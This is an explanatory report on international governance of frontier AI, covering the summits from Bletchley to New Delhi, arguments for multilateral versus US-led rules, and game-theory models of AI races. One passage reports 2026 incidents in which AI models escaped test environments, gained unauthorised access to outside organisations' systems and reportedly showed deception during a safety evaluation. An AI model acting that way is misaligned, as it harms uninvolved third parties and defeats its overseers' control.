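# Multilateral and US-Led Approaches to Governing Frontier AI

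## Frontier AI guardrails and who sets them

Frontier AI usually refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. A few firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, make these models. Since 2023 governments have been trying to agree on safety rules for frontier AI, but they disagree about who should write them: all states together, a coalition led by the United States, or each state for itself.

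In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, twenty-eight states and the European Union defined frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". They also included some narrow, specialised systems that could cause harm.

A definition of frontier AI that refers to "today" covers different models as time passes. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). A rule that covers only the current frontier would therefore have stopped covering a leading model from early 2025 within about a year, even though the model had not become any safer. A rule with a fixed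 threshold has the opposite problem, because it soon covers ordinary models.

### What a guardrail looks like

A guardrail is a rule or safeguard that limits how people build, test, release or use a frontier model. Most proposals involve pre-release testing, incident reporting, limits on access or bans on dangerous capabilities.

Pre-release testing checks a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before the public can use it. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024 (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Under Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on June 2, 2026, developers may give the federal government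 access to a model for up to 30 days before release. Tanner and colleagues found no direct mention of testing in the order, and could not tell whether the early access would be used in CAISI's evaluations.

Incident reporting starts once a model is in use. Companies that place "high-risk" AI systems on the European Union's market will have to report serious incidents. Whether a system is high-risk depends on what it is used for, such as sorting job applicants, rather than on how capable its underlying model is. The EU has delayed the AI Act's high-risk obligations, including this one, by 16 months.

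Developers can limit who may use a model and on what terms. The United Nations panel reported that leading developers have begun to restrict access to models that cross certain risk thresholds. The developers set those thresholds themselves, and no outsider verifies them. Access limits also depend on the company keeping the model on its own servers. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and the panel judged the developer's ability to prevent misuse of such a model to be "almost none". Some governments find open-weight models attractive because no foreign company can revoke a model that already runs on local machines. These governments want AI sovereignty, the ability to use, build and govern AI without another government's permission.

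A ban on a dangerous capability would forbid, for example, the release of any model that can help a terrorist group make a biological weapon. Governments have described such capabilities more readily than they have banned them. The international text that comes closest to a ban is the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, issued in October 2023. According to AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, the code includes a prohibition on applications that undermine democratic values or human rights. The code is voluntary, and this prohibition covers uses rather than capabilities. Banning a capability is harder, partly because developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it.

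### Who belongs, and whether the rules bind

An arrangement is multilateral if it is open in principle to all states, or to a broad and politically mixed group, with no single state in charge. In a US-led coalition, a selected group of states coordinates rules or access under American leadership. A unilateral control is a measure one state imposes alone that also binds people or companies abroad.

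These labels describe membership, not whether anyone has to obey. A binding rule creates a legal duty, while a voluntary one is a political promise with no legal penalty for breaking it. For frontier AI, a decision by one government has so far tended to carry more weight than a text with dozens of signatories.

The Bletchley Declaration is multilateral, voluntary and not legally binding. Its signatories state their commitments with verbs such as "affirm" and "resolve", and they recognise that their approaches may differ with national circumstances and laws. The Trump administration acted alone in June 2026 when it placed legally binding export controls on Anthropic's latest models, and foreign customers had no say in the decision.

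Other combinations exist too:

- Pax Silica, a group for securing technology supply chains that the US State Department coordinates, is American-led, but its founding declaration is non-binding.
- Executive Order 14409 is the act of a single government and asks only for voluntary cooperation. It expressly disclaims any licensing regime.
- The Chemical Weapons Convention is both multilateral and binding.

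An agreement with wide membership can be legally binding, as the Chemical Weapons Convention is, but no equivalent exists for frontier models. When the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) was published, the Council of Europe was negotiating what the British hosts called the first intergovernmental treaty on AI, but that treaty dealt with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

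Some arrangements don't fit neatly into this scheme. The EU's AI Act is a shared law for its member states, but it works much like unilateral control for a developer in San Francisco or Bengaluru who wants European customers. The G7 is too small, and its members' politics too similar, to count as multilateral here, but it isn't clearly US-led either, because it took up AI under Japan's presidency.

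### Where the computing power is

Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power. In 2025 the United States hosted 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI supercomputers, China hosted 15%, and the rest of the world hosted 10%, according to the United Nations panel. The shares are based on where the machines are located, so an American company's data centre in India counts as Indian.

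The gap between the United States and China is narrower when measured by finished models, but other countries still trail far behind. US-based institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, those in China 35, and those in all other countries 13. Private firms accounted for 91% of notable models, so companies make many decisions about safeguards and release before any government sees them.

American control also has limits. Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, is American, but the most advanced chips come largely from TSMC in Taiwan, and the machines that print them come from ASML in the Netherlands. Each of the three companies has at least 80% of its market.

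Britain's and India's shares both fall within that last 10%, so both countries depend largely on foreign companies for the most capable models, which foreign governments can restrict. Each can still test models, regulate its own market and bargain with partners, but the panel warned that countries in this position may gain access to AI while losing practical control over its standards and safeguards.

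### From Bletchley to Paris

Between 2023 and 2025, governments produced six main international texts on advanced AI, all of them voluntary. The texts differed mostly in who took part.

| Text | Date | Participants | China | India | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code of conduct | October 2023 | G7 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 states and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
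| Bletchley testing statement | November 2023 | 10 states, the EU and 10 companies | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration | May 2024 | 10 states and the EU | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | May 2024 | 27 states and the EU | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris statement | February 2025 | 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The Hiroshima process began in 2023 under Japan's presidency of the G7. Its code offers "voluntary guidance" to organisations that develop advanced AI, and the G7 (2023) leaders welcomed it and promised to keep it under review. For more than a year, there was no common way to see what companies had done to follow it. On February 7, 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mainly rich countries, launched the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Companies describe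 their own safety practices, and the OECD publishes the reports. This makes it easier to compare companies' promises, but a company's description of itself is weak evidence that it keeps them. In May 2026, the OECD (2026) simplified the framework to draw in smaller firms. When G7 leaders met in France the next month, their texts did not mention the process.

Britain convened the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. China, India, Britain and the United States all signed the summit's declaration, agreeing that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also agreed that many of the risks are international and that cooperation is the best way to deal with them. They promised shared research into the risks and left each state to develop its own policies.

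A smaller group met on the second day to handle the practical business. *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement published by the UK government, records that ten states and the EU took up the testing of new models together with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. China and India were not among the states. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) reported that Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, argued that the public should not rely on companies to "mark their own homework".

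The British chair's summary described the result as an agreement on "state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. The statement itself is weaker. In it, governments "recognise their increasing role" in seeing that outside evaluations happen, and they plan to invest in testing "depending on their circumstances". Axios called the agreement non-binding, which is the fair reading. The UK government also recorded that several participants thought voluntary commitments would need a legal footing in due course. It noted a suggestion that, in some circumstances, developers should have to prove a model safe before deploying it.

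The next summit, co-hosted by South Korea and Britain, took place on May 21 and 22, 2024. The Australian government reproduced the summit's three outcome texts in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders' declaration had the same government participants as the Bletchley testing statement: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, the United States and the EU. India joined the wider ministerial statement on the second day, but China joined neither the declaration nor the ministerial statement.

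The ministers' text describes the dangers more specifically than the other five. It covers models that could meaningfully help non-state actors make or use chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds, the points at which such risks would become severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the following summit in France.

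The statement from that summit, held in Paris on February 10 and 11, 2025, contains no thresholds. It has a broader agenda and many more signatories (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). Its priorities were access for poorer countries, open and trustworthy AI, jobs, energy use and avoiding market concentration. A short passage on safety commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments launched there. China and India signed the statement, but six states that had joined the Bletchley Declaration did not: Britain, the United States, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye.

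The UK and US seem to have declined to sign the declaration for nearly opposite reasons. Baroness Twycross (2025), a British minister, wrote to a member of the House of Lords in July 2025 that the government agreed with much of the declaration but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough on national security. However, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

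The American government gave no reasons, the Law Gazette reported. The best guide is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit, in which he warned against an "overly precautionary regulatory regime". *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, quotes him as saying "I am not here to talk about AI safety" and reports speculation that the statement's language on diversity and inclusion had also put the Americans off. This evidence suggests that Britain wanted more about security in the text while the United States wanted less regulation of any kind, so a redraft that satisfied one might well have lost the other's support.

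India agreed to host the next summit in 2026. The signatories in Paris reaffirmed a plan for two new United Nations bodies, a scientific panel and a dialogue among all member states, and the General Assembly set up both in 2025. In December 2025, the United States launched Pax Silica with partners it had chosen.

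## The arguments for common rules and for American leadership

The dispute over the Paris statement was about what a shared text should contain. Some argue that all states should write such a text, and others that a smaller group led by the United States should. Each case consists of several claims, and it is possible to accept some and reject others.

### Harm that crosses borders

Supporters of common rules begin with the claim that AI can hurt people in countries that had no part in building it. The Bletchley Declaration made the same point, and *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the declaration before concluding that states have an international obligation to address the threat.

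For AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, this was largely a forecast until 2026. On July 21 that year, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic responded by reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), says that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three outside organisations, in incidents going back to April. The first two organisations Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. In one case, software that a model had placed on a public registry ran on 15 outside machines, one of them at a security company with no connection to the test. In August, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs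 of deception during safety tests* reported that agents powered by the two companies' models had taken unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation.

These cases are incomplete evidence of cross-border harm. Anthropic did not name the three organisations, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of its models' break-ins crossed a national border. The cases do show that a failure inside one company's test can affect third parties, and a model with internet access can reach a foreign company as easily as a domestic one. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with its testing contractor that had left internet access open, and considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

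That explanation suggests an objection to the whole premise. If the fault lies in a laboratory in California, an American rule on how laboratories seal their tests would protect everyone, and nobody needs a treaty. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, make the related point that, because so few places can build or regulate advanced AI, an agreement between China, the EU and the United States might be enough to handle the main risks, leaving aside questions of legitimacy.

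Supporters of common rules can answer that a government will do too little to prevent damage that falls partly on foreigners, who cannot vote in its elections. This seems right about the incentives. It shows that the home state's rules may be too weak, but it doesn't show that 190 states would write better ones.

### Competition between careful and fast developers

A second claim is that competition rewards developers for skipping safeguards. On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,100 employees of leading technology firms published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Reuters reported that they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The statement does not call for a pause. Fortune (2026) listed among the signatories Anthropic's chief executive, Dario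 Amodei, and the chief scientists of its rivals OpenAI and Meta. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the statement argues that no company or country can slow down alone.

People who run AI companies know the competitive pressure firsthand, but they also have a stake in the rules, since a rule that slows everyone protects whoever is already ahead. A stronger objection is that self-interest might produce restraint without any rules, because a disaster would ruin the company or country that caused it along with everyone else.

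That depends on the stakes. In a simple example, two states each choose to develop AI carefully or fast. The numbers are invented, and higher numbers mean better results.

*Illustration, part one. Each cell gives State A's result, then State B's.*

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A is fast | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by going fast and 3 by being careful. If B goes fast, A gets 2 by going fast and 1 by being careful. So A goes fast whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. They end up with 2 each when they could have had 3 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both going fast is the only stable outcome, meaning one that neither state can improve on by changing only its own choice.

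The payoff to a state that is fast while the other is careful could instead be 2 lower, because of a trade penalty, a cut-off from advanced chips or damage from its own accident.

*Illustration, part two. A state that is fast alone loses 2.*

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| A is fast | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both states being careful is now stable, because a state that switched to going fast would drop from 3 to 2. But both going fast is also stable, because a state that switched to being careful would drop from 2 to 1. The penalty therefore makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. If A puts the chance that B will be careful at *p*, being careful is worth 1 + 2*p* to A on average and going fast is worth 2, so A should be careful only if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. Two states that distrust each other would keep going fast.

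The expected penalty also has to exceed 1 to deter anyone, so a penalty of 2 does not work if fewer than half of the cheats are caught. Taking 2 from every fast state, even when both are fast, would make both states being careful the only stable outcome. But somebody would then have to punish both states at once, and no authority above two great powers can do that.

Researchers disagree about which table is closer to the real race. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues for something like the first. Under the paper's stronger assumptions, universal acceleration is the only equilibrium, even though everyone would prefer coordinated restraint. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the second is closer, because a race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, endangers the winner too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also finds this second structure, which game theorists call a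 stag hunt or trust dilemma. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that a stag hunt is the easier problem, because anything that would solve a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or to pause. The result depends mainly on how bad each state thinks losing control would be, compared with the value of winning safely. If both think it would be bad enough, each pauses whatever the other does. If they care less about it and are nearly level, both race. Between these cases, the states may face a trust game like the one in the second table, or a situation the table cannot show, in which the leader pauses and the state behind races to catch up. Roussel and colleagues think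 the room for a stable pause is still limited but growing, and they cite expert statements and opinion polls. This evidence shows that more people are worried, but it is less informative about how the two governments that matter would weigh the danger against losing.

The same pattern appears among firms. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two companies that continuously choose how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a fixed speed. There is no danger as long as the leading company's capability stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, both companies risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. If this risk is low, the only equilibrium is racing, and if it is high, the only equilibrium is pacing, in which the leader holds back until safety research catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen.

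For two companies that start level and right at the safety line, pacing is worth more than racing once the risk of disaster reaches (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). Here *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the companies' top speed, and *α* − *β* is the rate at which both companies' profits grow if they race side by side. If racing raises profits by 4% a year and safety research moves at half of top speed, the threshold is a constant 2% risk of disaster a year. These inputs are made up, but the example shows that both companies can gain from slowing down together even when the danger is not enormous.

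Fudenberg and Koh also found that hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. A company that can work in secret before releasing a model can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, the competition argument most strongly supports a fairly modest common rule that requires developers to reveal what their unreleased models can do.

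### Lax states and absent authors

Strict rules in one state are also less effective if developers or users can leave for a laxer one. The risk of frontier developers leaving is easy to exaggerate, because their data centres, chips and staff are hard to move, and moving would not exempt them from the EU's AI Act if they still wanted European customers.

Governments nevertheless act as if investment might go elsewhere. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London institute Chatham House, recounts how France and Germany, citing competitiveness, successfully lobbied to weaken the EU AI Act's requirements for the general models that underlie other systems. Britain's government promised AI regulation and then concentrated on attracting American investment. Users can also get around stricter rules at home by downloading an open-weight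 model from a country with looser ones.

Robert Trager and colleagues address this problem in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), which proposes an international organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions rather than individual companies. Member states would refuse imports made with AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also deny those jurisdictions specialised chips. This would formalise the penalty described in the illustration. It would hurt a small state badly but do much less harm to China. If the United States or China stayed out, the certificate might come to indicate membership of a bloc rather than compliance with a safety standard.

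Finally, supporters of common rules argue that rules last longer when those bound by them helped to write them. Roberts and colleagues give an example from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation. States that had not helped to draft its treaties sometimes refused to ratify them because they thought the process lacked legitimacy, and pushed for talks at the UN instead.

The banking rules that followed the financial crisis of 2007–08 are a counterexample. Rich countries dominated the institutions that wrote them, and poorer ones had little influence, as Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge. Yet the resulting Basel III standards on bank capital are still in use, and most major financial centres follow them. The two cases may be compatible because China, India and Brazil, which follow Basel III, belong to the G20, where much of the political coordination took place. The rules held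 even though many states had no part in writing them, but the states whose banks mattered most did take part. For AI, that supports including China in writing the rules more clearly than it supports including every state.

Texts written by many countries also tend to be vague. All G20 members, including China and the EU's largest states, support "fairness" in AI. Roberts and colleagues observe that in the EU the principle meant banning certain facial recognition technologies, while China permitted systems that recognise ethnicity, in the name of social stability. Even a detailed text may change little. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in November 2021, but when Roberts and colleagues wrote, fewer than a quarter had worked with the agency to put its policy tools into practice. Wilkinson and colleagues see the same danger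 in the UN's consensus decision-making, which pulls a text towards whatever the most reluctant member will accept.

Weak agreements do give states a common language and somewhere to meet, as their defenders usually argue, but this is a better reason to hold meetings than to expect rules from them. A more promising answer is to divide the work among several bodies. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) separates four jobs: building scientific consensus, setting and perhaps monitoring standards, spreading access to the technology, and conducting safety research together. A scientific panel can include every state without much loss, but a body that monitors standards needs members who will accept inspection.

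Roberts and colleagues, replying to Ho's paper and others like it, thought ambitious new institutions were politically unrealistic and recommended strengthening the loose set of existing ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, proposes that Washington and Beijing jointly lead an agreement to cap the size of training runs and limit the most dangerous research. Verification would be central because the parties would not trust one another.

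### The case for American leadership

Most of the companies that a frontier rule would have to bind are American. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, emphasized this in New Delhi in February 2026. In Kratsios (2026), *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, he said that the four largest US AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure that year, and that more than three-quarters of the billion people using the leading American platforms were outside the United States. Washington has legal authority over these companies, so a rule it makes for them reaches most of the world's users without negotiation.

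The United States may have the authority to regulate AI but not be willing to use it. In a March 2026 paper, Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the country has no incentive to constrain its industry through international agreements when it can regulate at home, and that it currently prefers to shield the industry from any regulation. The export controls on Anthropic's models that June showed that this reluctance has limits, but controlling who abroad may use a model does not make the model safer.

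Speed is perhaps the most attractive part of the case. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei complains that AI moves far faster than political institutions. He notes that in only four years, models went from barely being able to program to doing most of the programming at the leading AI firms. Council of Europe treaties have historically taken a long time to ratify. At Bletchley, the small group that met on the second day agreed on testing, while the full summit produced only a declaration.

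Small groups do not always act quickly. Roberts and colleagues report that the Global Partnership on AI, which began with 15 founding members in 2020, made little progress towards meaningful governance. They also found that G7 members, supposedly like-minded, disagreed about what kinds of international instrument to develop. A supporter of American leadership can reply that these groups had no leader, and that somebody has to settle such disputes. That may well be true, but it means that the speed comes more from American authority than from small numbers, and that partners get it by giving up some of their say.

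In return, these states would mainly get access. The United States can offer chips, models and finance to states that follow its rules, and withhold them from states that don't. In New Delhi, Kratsios announced new AI programmes at several US development and export finance agencies, and a scheme to send volunteers with technical skills to countries that import American AI. He presented these as help with adoption and attached no safety conditions. The United States could add such conditions, and a state that went fast alone would then lose access, which would work like the penalty in the illustration.

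But a benefit that one government controls can disappear when that government changes its mind. Kratsios himself reminded the audience that the previous administration's "diffusion framework" for AI exports had put partner countries like India in "a supposed second tier". President Trump repealed it. India's position got worse and then better because of decisions in Washington, and a later president could reverse it again. A state that has built its hospitals or tax system on American models would have a lot to lose from such a reversal.

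Partners have some leverage. Wilkinson and colleagues note that middle powers control some of the bottlenecks in the supply chain, and the Netherlands and Taiwan could plausibly bargain for guarantees. Britain and India have less to bargain with. A binding treaty that fixed the terms of access would be worth more to them than a promise of friendship, but an administration that values its freedom of action will be slow to sign one.

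The final argument is about secrecy. Test results showing how a model could help someone attack a power grid or make a pathogen are useful to attackers as well as defenders, so governments will not share them with 190 states. Allies already have channels for sharing such material. Wilkinson and colleagues, who do not advocate American leadership, judge that the most feasible crisis teams would come from allied countries' AI institutes and draw on existing arrangements such as the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

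The July incidents show what countries outside an alliance could lose. Some of the organisations that Anthropic's models had entered learned of it only because Anthropic told them. If allied governments shared such findings only among themselves, a victim in Brazil or Indonesia might never learn of the breach. In Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that no single company working in secret will solve AI safety. His company publishes open models and so has a commercial stake in openness. But a government can warn a victim, or announce that a model has failed a test, without publishing the method of attack.

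### Legitimacy and the exclusion of China

In a blueprint for a US federal framework, OpenAI argues that democracies are uniquely placed to ensure that powerful AI is developed responsibly, because they combine innovation with public accountability, independent oversight and the ability to correct course through elections. This is a sound reason to prefer democratic governments to companies acting alone. It is a weaker reason for other countries to accept American rules, because the accountability OpenAI describes does not extend to voters in India or Britain, who cannot vote out an American president.

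One could reply that a global body in which every government has an equal voice is not obviously more legitimate, since it would include governments that nobody elected. The United States could also earn some legitimacy by consulting its partners and explaining its decisions, but it would be hard to show that it would do so when consultation interfered with its plans.

China's exclusion is a different problem because it affects whether the rules would work. A coalition could make its own members careful while leaving China, the second-largest developer, free to go fast. In the illustration, this is the outcome where the careful state gets 1. Members would be increasingly tempted to relax their own rules.

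Exclusion can also make later agreement harder. Roberts and colleagues report that a Chinese delegate told the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, that American export controls undermined the prospects for global cooperation.

Defenders of a coalition usually answer that it should form first and negotiate with China later. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) combines a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies with bodies modelled on nuclear oversight, and leaves agreements with adversaries to the fifth and last phase. This order makes some sense, since allies who have already agreed on a test can make Beijing a concrete offer. But it assumes that China will wait and then accept rules it did not write. Experience with the Council of Europe's treaties casts doubt on the second assumption.

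Bringing China in from the start risks producing rules that nobody can check. Wilkinson and colleagues judge that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes, and a strict agreement might well require such checks. Starting with a coalition instead risks producing rules that don't cover China.

### Whether global bodies would slow useful development

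Kratsios also made an argument that supports American independence more than American leadership. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he told the summit. In his view, AI policy that focuses on safety and speculative risks inhibits competition, entrenches incumbents and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. He compared AI to nuclear power, whose potential, he said, went unrealised for decades. He concluded that governance should be local.

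The worry about delay is reasonable. If AI can improve diagnosis or crop yields, waiting a year for an international licence would also harm people, mostly in poorer countries. But Kratsios was criticising powers that no global body has. The UN's new dialogue cannot license or stop a model, and the international texts from Hiroshima to Paris were all voluntary. His objection is to what such bodies might become, and one answer would be to give them powers only over catastrophic risks, not over uses such as medicine and farming.

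The nuclear comparison can also support the case for safeguards. Accidents can hold back a technology as much as regulation can, because they destroy public trust, and Kratsios himself named a lack of trust as one of the two main limits on American adoption. A safeguard that prevents a disaster could therefore speed up the spread of AI overall.

His argument also fits poorly with a coalition under American direction. If governance must be local because each country knows its own needs, that applies to rules made in Washington as much as to those made in New York or Geneva. A government could consistently argue for local governance while telling its partners to buy American systems and regulate them as they please, but not easily while asking them to adopt American guardrails, as the coalition proposed at the G7 in June would require.

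### Whether it takes a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that either side can win the argument in normal times. They argue that the political economy of AI makes binding coordination on frontier AI nearly impossible, and that rapid progress may become feasible only when the consequences of doing nothing become too serious to ignore. They want governments to have plans ready in case a crisis comes.

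In their main examples, some crises led to lasting international governance and others led to very little. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 led to binding conventions on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had blocked. The financial crisis led to the Basel III rules and the Financial Stability Board, which still monitors the financial system. The WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in 2017. It changed how Britain handles cyberattacks but led to very little international governance. COVID-19 killed more than seven million people by the official count, but it led to hardly any lasting arrangements for handling the next emergency that crosses borders.

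From these cases, Wilkinson and colleagues infer that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules when the problem is undeniable, it hurts the major powers about equally, experts in the affected field already have authority, and there are institutions that can act. The list is plausible, but they drew it from a handful of episodes whose outcomes they already knew, and nobody has tested it on a new case.

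The July 2026 incidents allow a rough first test of the Chatham House list. Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026) reported that OpenAI called its own case an "unprecedented cyber incident". The cause was unusually clear because the companies disclosed it themselves. But the damage was small and reached only a few organisations, so no major power had reason to think it had suffered as much as its rivals. The political response was also small. On August 4, the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition* (2026) cited the incidents in calling for mandatory rules and backing an international effort. This statement from one congressman falls far short of a treaty, which is roughly what one would expect from the Chatham House list.

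In the illustration, a crisis helps by convincing both states that going fast is worse for them than they had thought. It does not by itself make them trust each other, and a disaster with a disputed origin could reduce their trust, as COVID-19 did. Waiting for a crisis also works only if the crisis is bad enough to move governments and mild enough to recover from. If the danger is that people lose control of a very capable system, nobody can guarantee that the first serious case will be mild.

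*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which drew on role-playing exercises about the AI race, favours an earlier start. It concludes that the best chances come from recognising the problem early, building trust over years and eventually signing treaties with robust verification. Role-players do not face voters or shareholders, so this is a reason to try rather than a forecast of success. Wilkinson and colleagues would not object to trying, since they call their own approach second-best. They recommend drafting treaties in advance, and cite the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which cut the use of certain refrigerant gases. A full American draft existed for years before enough governments would agree to it.

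## India's AI Impact Summit and the New Delhi Declaration

India hosted the fourth global AI summit in New Delhi from February 16 to 20, 2026, five months before the July incidents, when no crisis was pressing governments to agree. It was the first summit in the series held in a developing country, and unlike the closed meeting at Bletchley, it was open to the public. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, puts attendance at about 600,000, including 22 heads of state or government. *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), by participants from the Washington think tank Brookings, puts it at 300,000 and calls the event "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference".

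Earlier summits had mostly focused on making frontier models safe. The Indian hosts wanted to focus instead on how countries that don't build such models can get access to them and use them in farming, health care and schools. They organised the work under three themes (people, planet and progress) and seven working groups, one of which dealt with safety.

Singh and colleagues counted references to "AI safety" in each summit's main text and found 15 at Bletchley, 14 in Seoul, 6 in Paris and none in New Delhi. Word counts are a crude measure, but the omission in New Delhi does not seem accidental. The working group was called "Safe and Trusted AI", while the matching section of the declaration is headed "Secure and Trusted AI". The group had proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared store of tools for testing models. The declaration has a "Trusted AI Commons", which looks like the same idea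 renamed.

### What the signatories agreed to

India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the declaration with a list of endorsers. The declaration has a section for each working group, and each section mentions at least one initiative that came out of the summit.

| Section | Initiative | What signatories do |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | Charter on access to computing, data and other basic resources | "Take note" |
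| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of AI uses that have worked | "Take note" |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a platform of testing tools and benchmarks | "Recognize" its development |
| Science | Network of institutions that use AI in research | "Take note" |
| Social empowerment | Platform for exchanging practices | "Take note" |
| Human capital | Principles for reskilling and a workforce playbook | "Take note" |
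| Resilience and efficiency | Principles on energy-efficient AI and an infrastructure playbook | "Recognize" the principles, "take note" of the playbook |

In diplomatic usage, a government that takes note of a document acknowledges that it exists but promises nothing about it. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration. The signatories come closest to a commitment when they say that the principles on efficient AI "would guide us", and they also undertake to work towards a shared understanding. The declaration has no deadline, budget, reporting duty or means of checking compliance, so a government could sign it and change nothing.

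The New Delhi Declaration contains almost nothing on frontier risks, and the words "frontier", "risk" and "safety" do not appear in it. The signatories agree that it "remains important" to understand AI's "potential security aspects", and they recognise the value of voluntary industry measures, technical fixes and policies that enable innovation. Two years earlier in Seoul, ministers had written about models that escape human control or help terrorists make biological weapons. The declaration mentions neither these dangers nor governments' earlier discussions of them.

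The declaration was released late on Saturday, February 21, a day after the summit closed. Press reports disagree about how many governments signed it, mainly because some counted organisations and more signatories joined later. Dawn's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reported 86 countries, which together with two international organisations make up the official first total of 88. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined by February 24, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The ministry's list now has 92 signatories: 90 states, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

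The United States, China, Russia, Britain and India all signed the New Delhi Declaration, as did Iran, Israel and Ukraine. No earlier summit text had such a range of signatories. Several developing countries are missing, however, including South Africa, Nigeria, Pakistan, Argentina and Türkiye.

Negotiators finished most of the bargaining before delegates arrived. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft that EU officials circulated on February 10, matches the final version almost word for word. Five days of speeches and an extra day's wait changed little except the number of signatories.

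### The companies' separate promises

On February 19, India's electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Thirteen developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and the Indian firm Sarvam AI, signed the two voluntary commitments. The first is to publish anonymised, aggregated information about how people use their systems, so that governments can study the effects on jobs and productivity. The second is to test models better in languages and cultures that developers have neglected.

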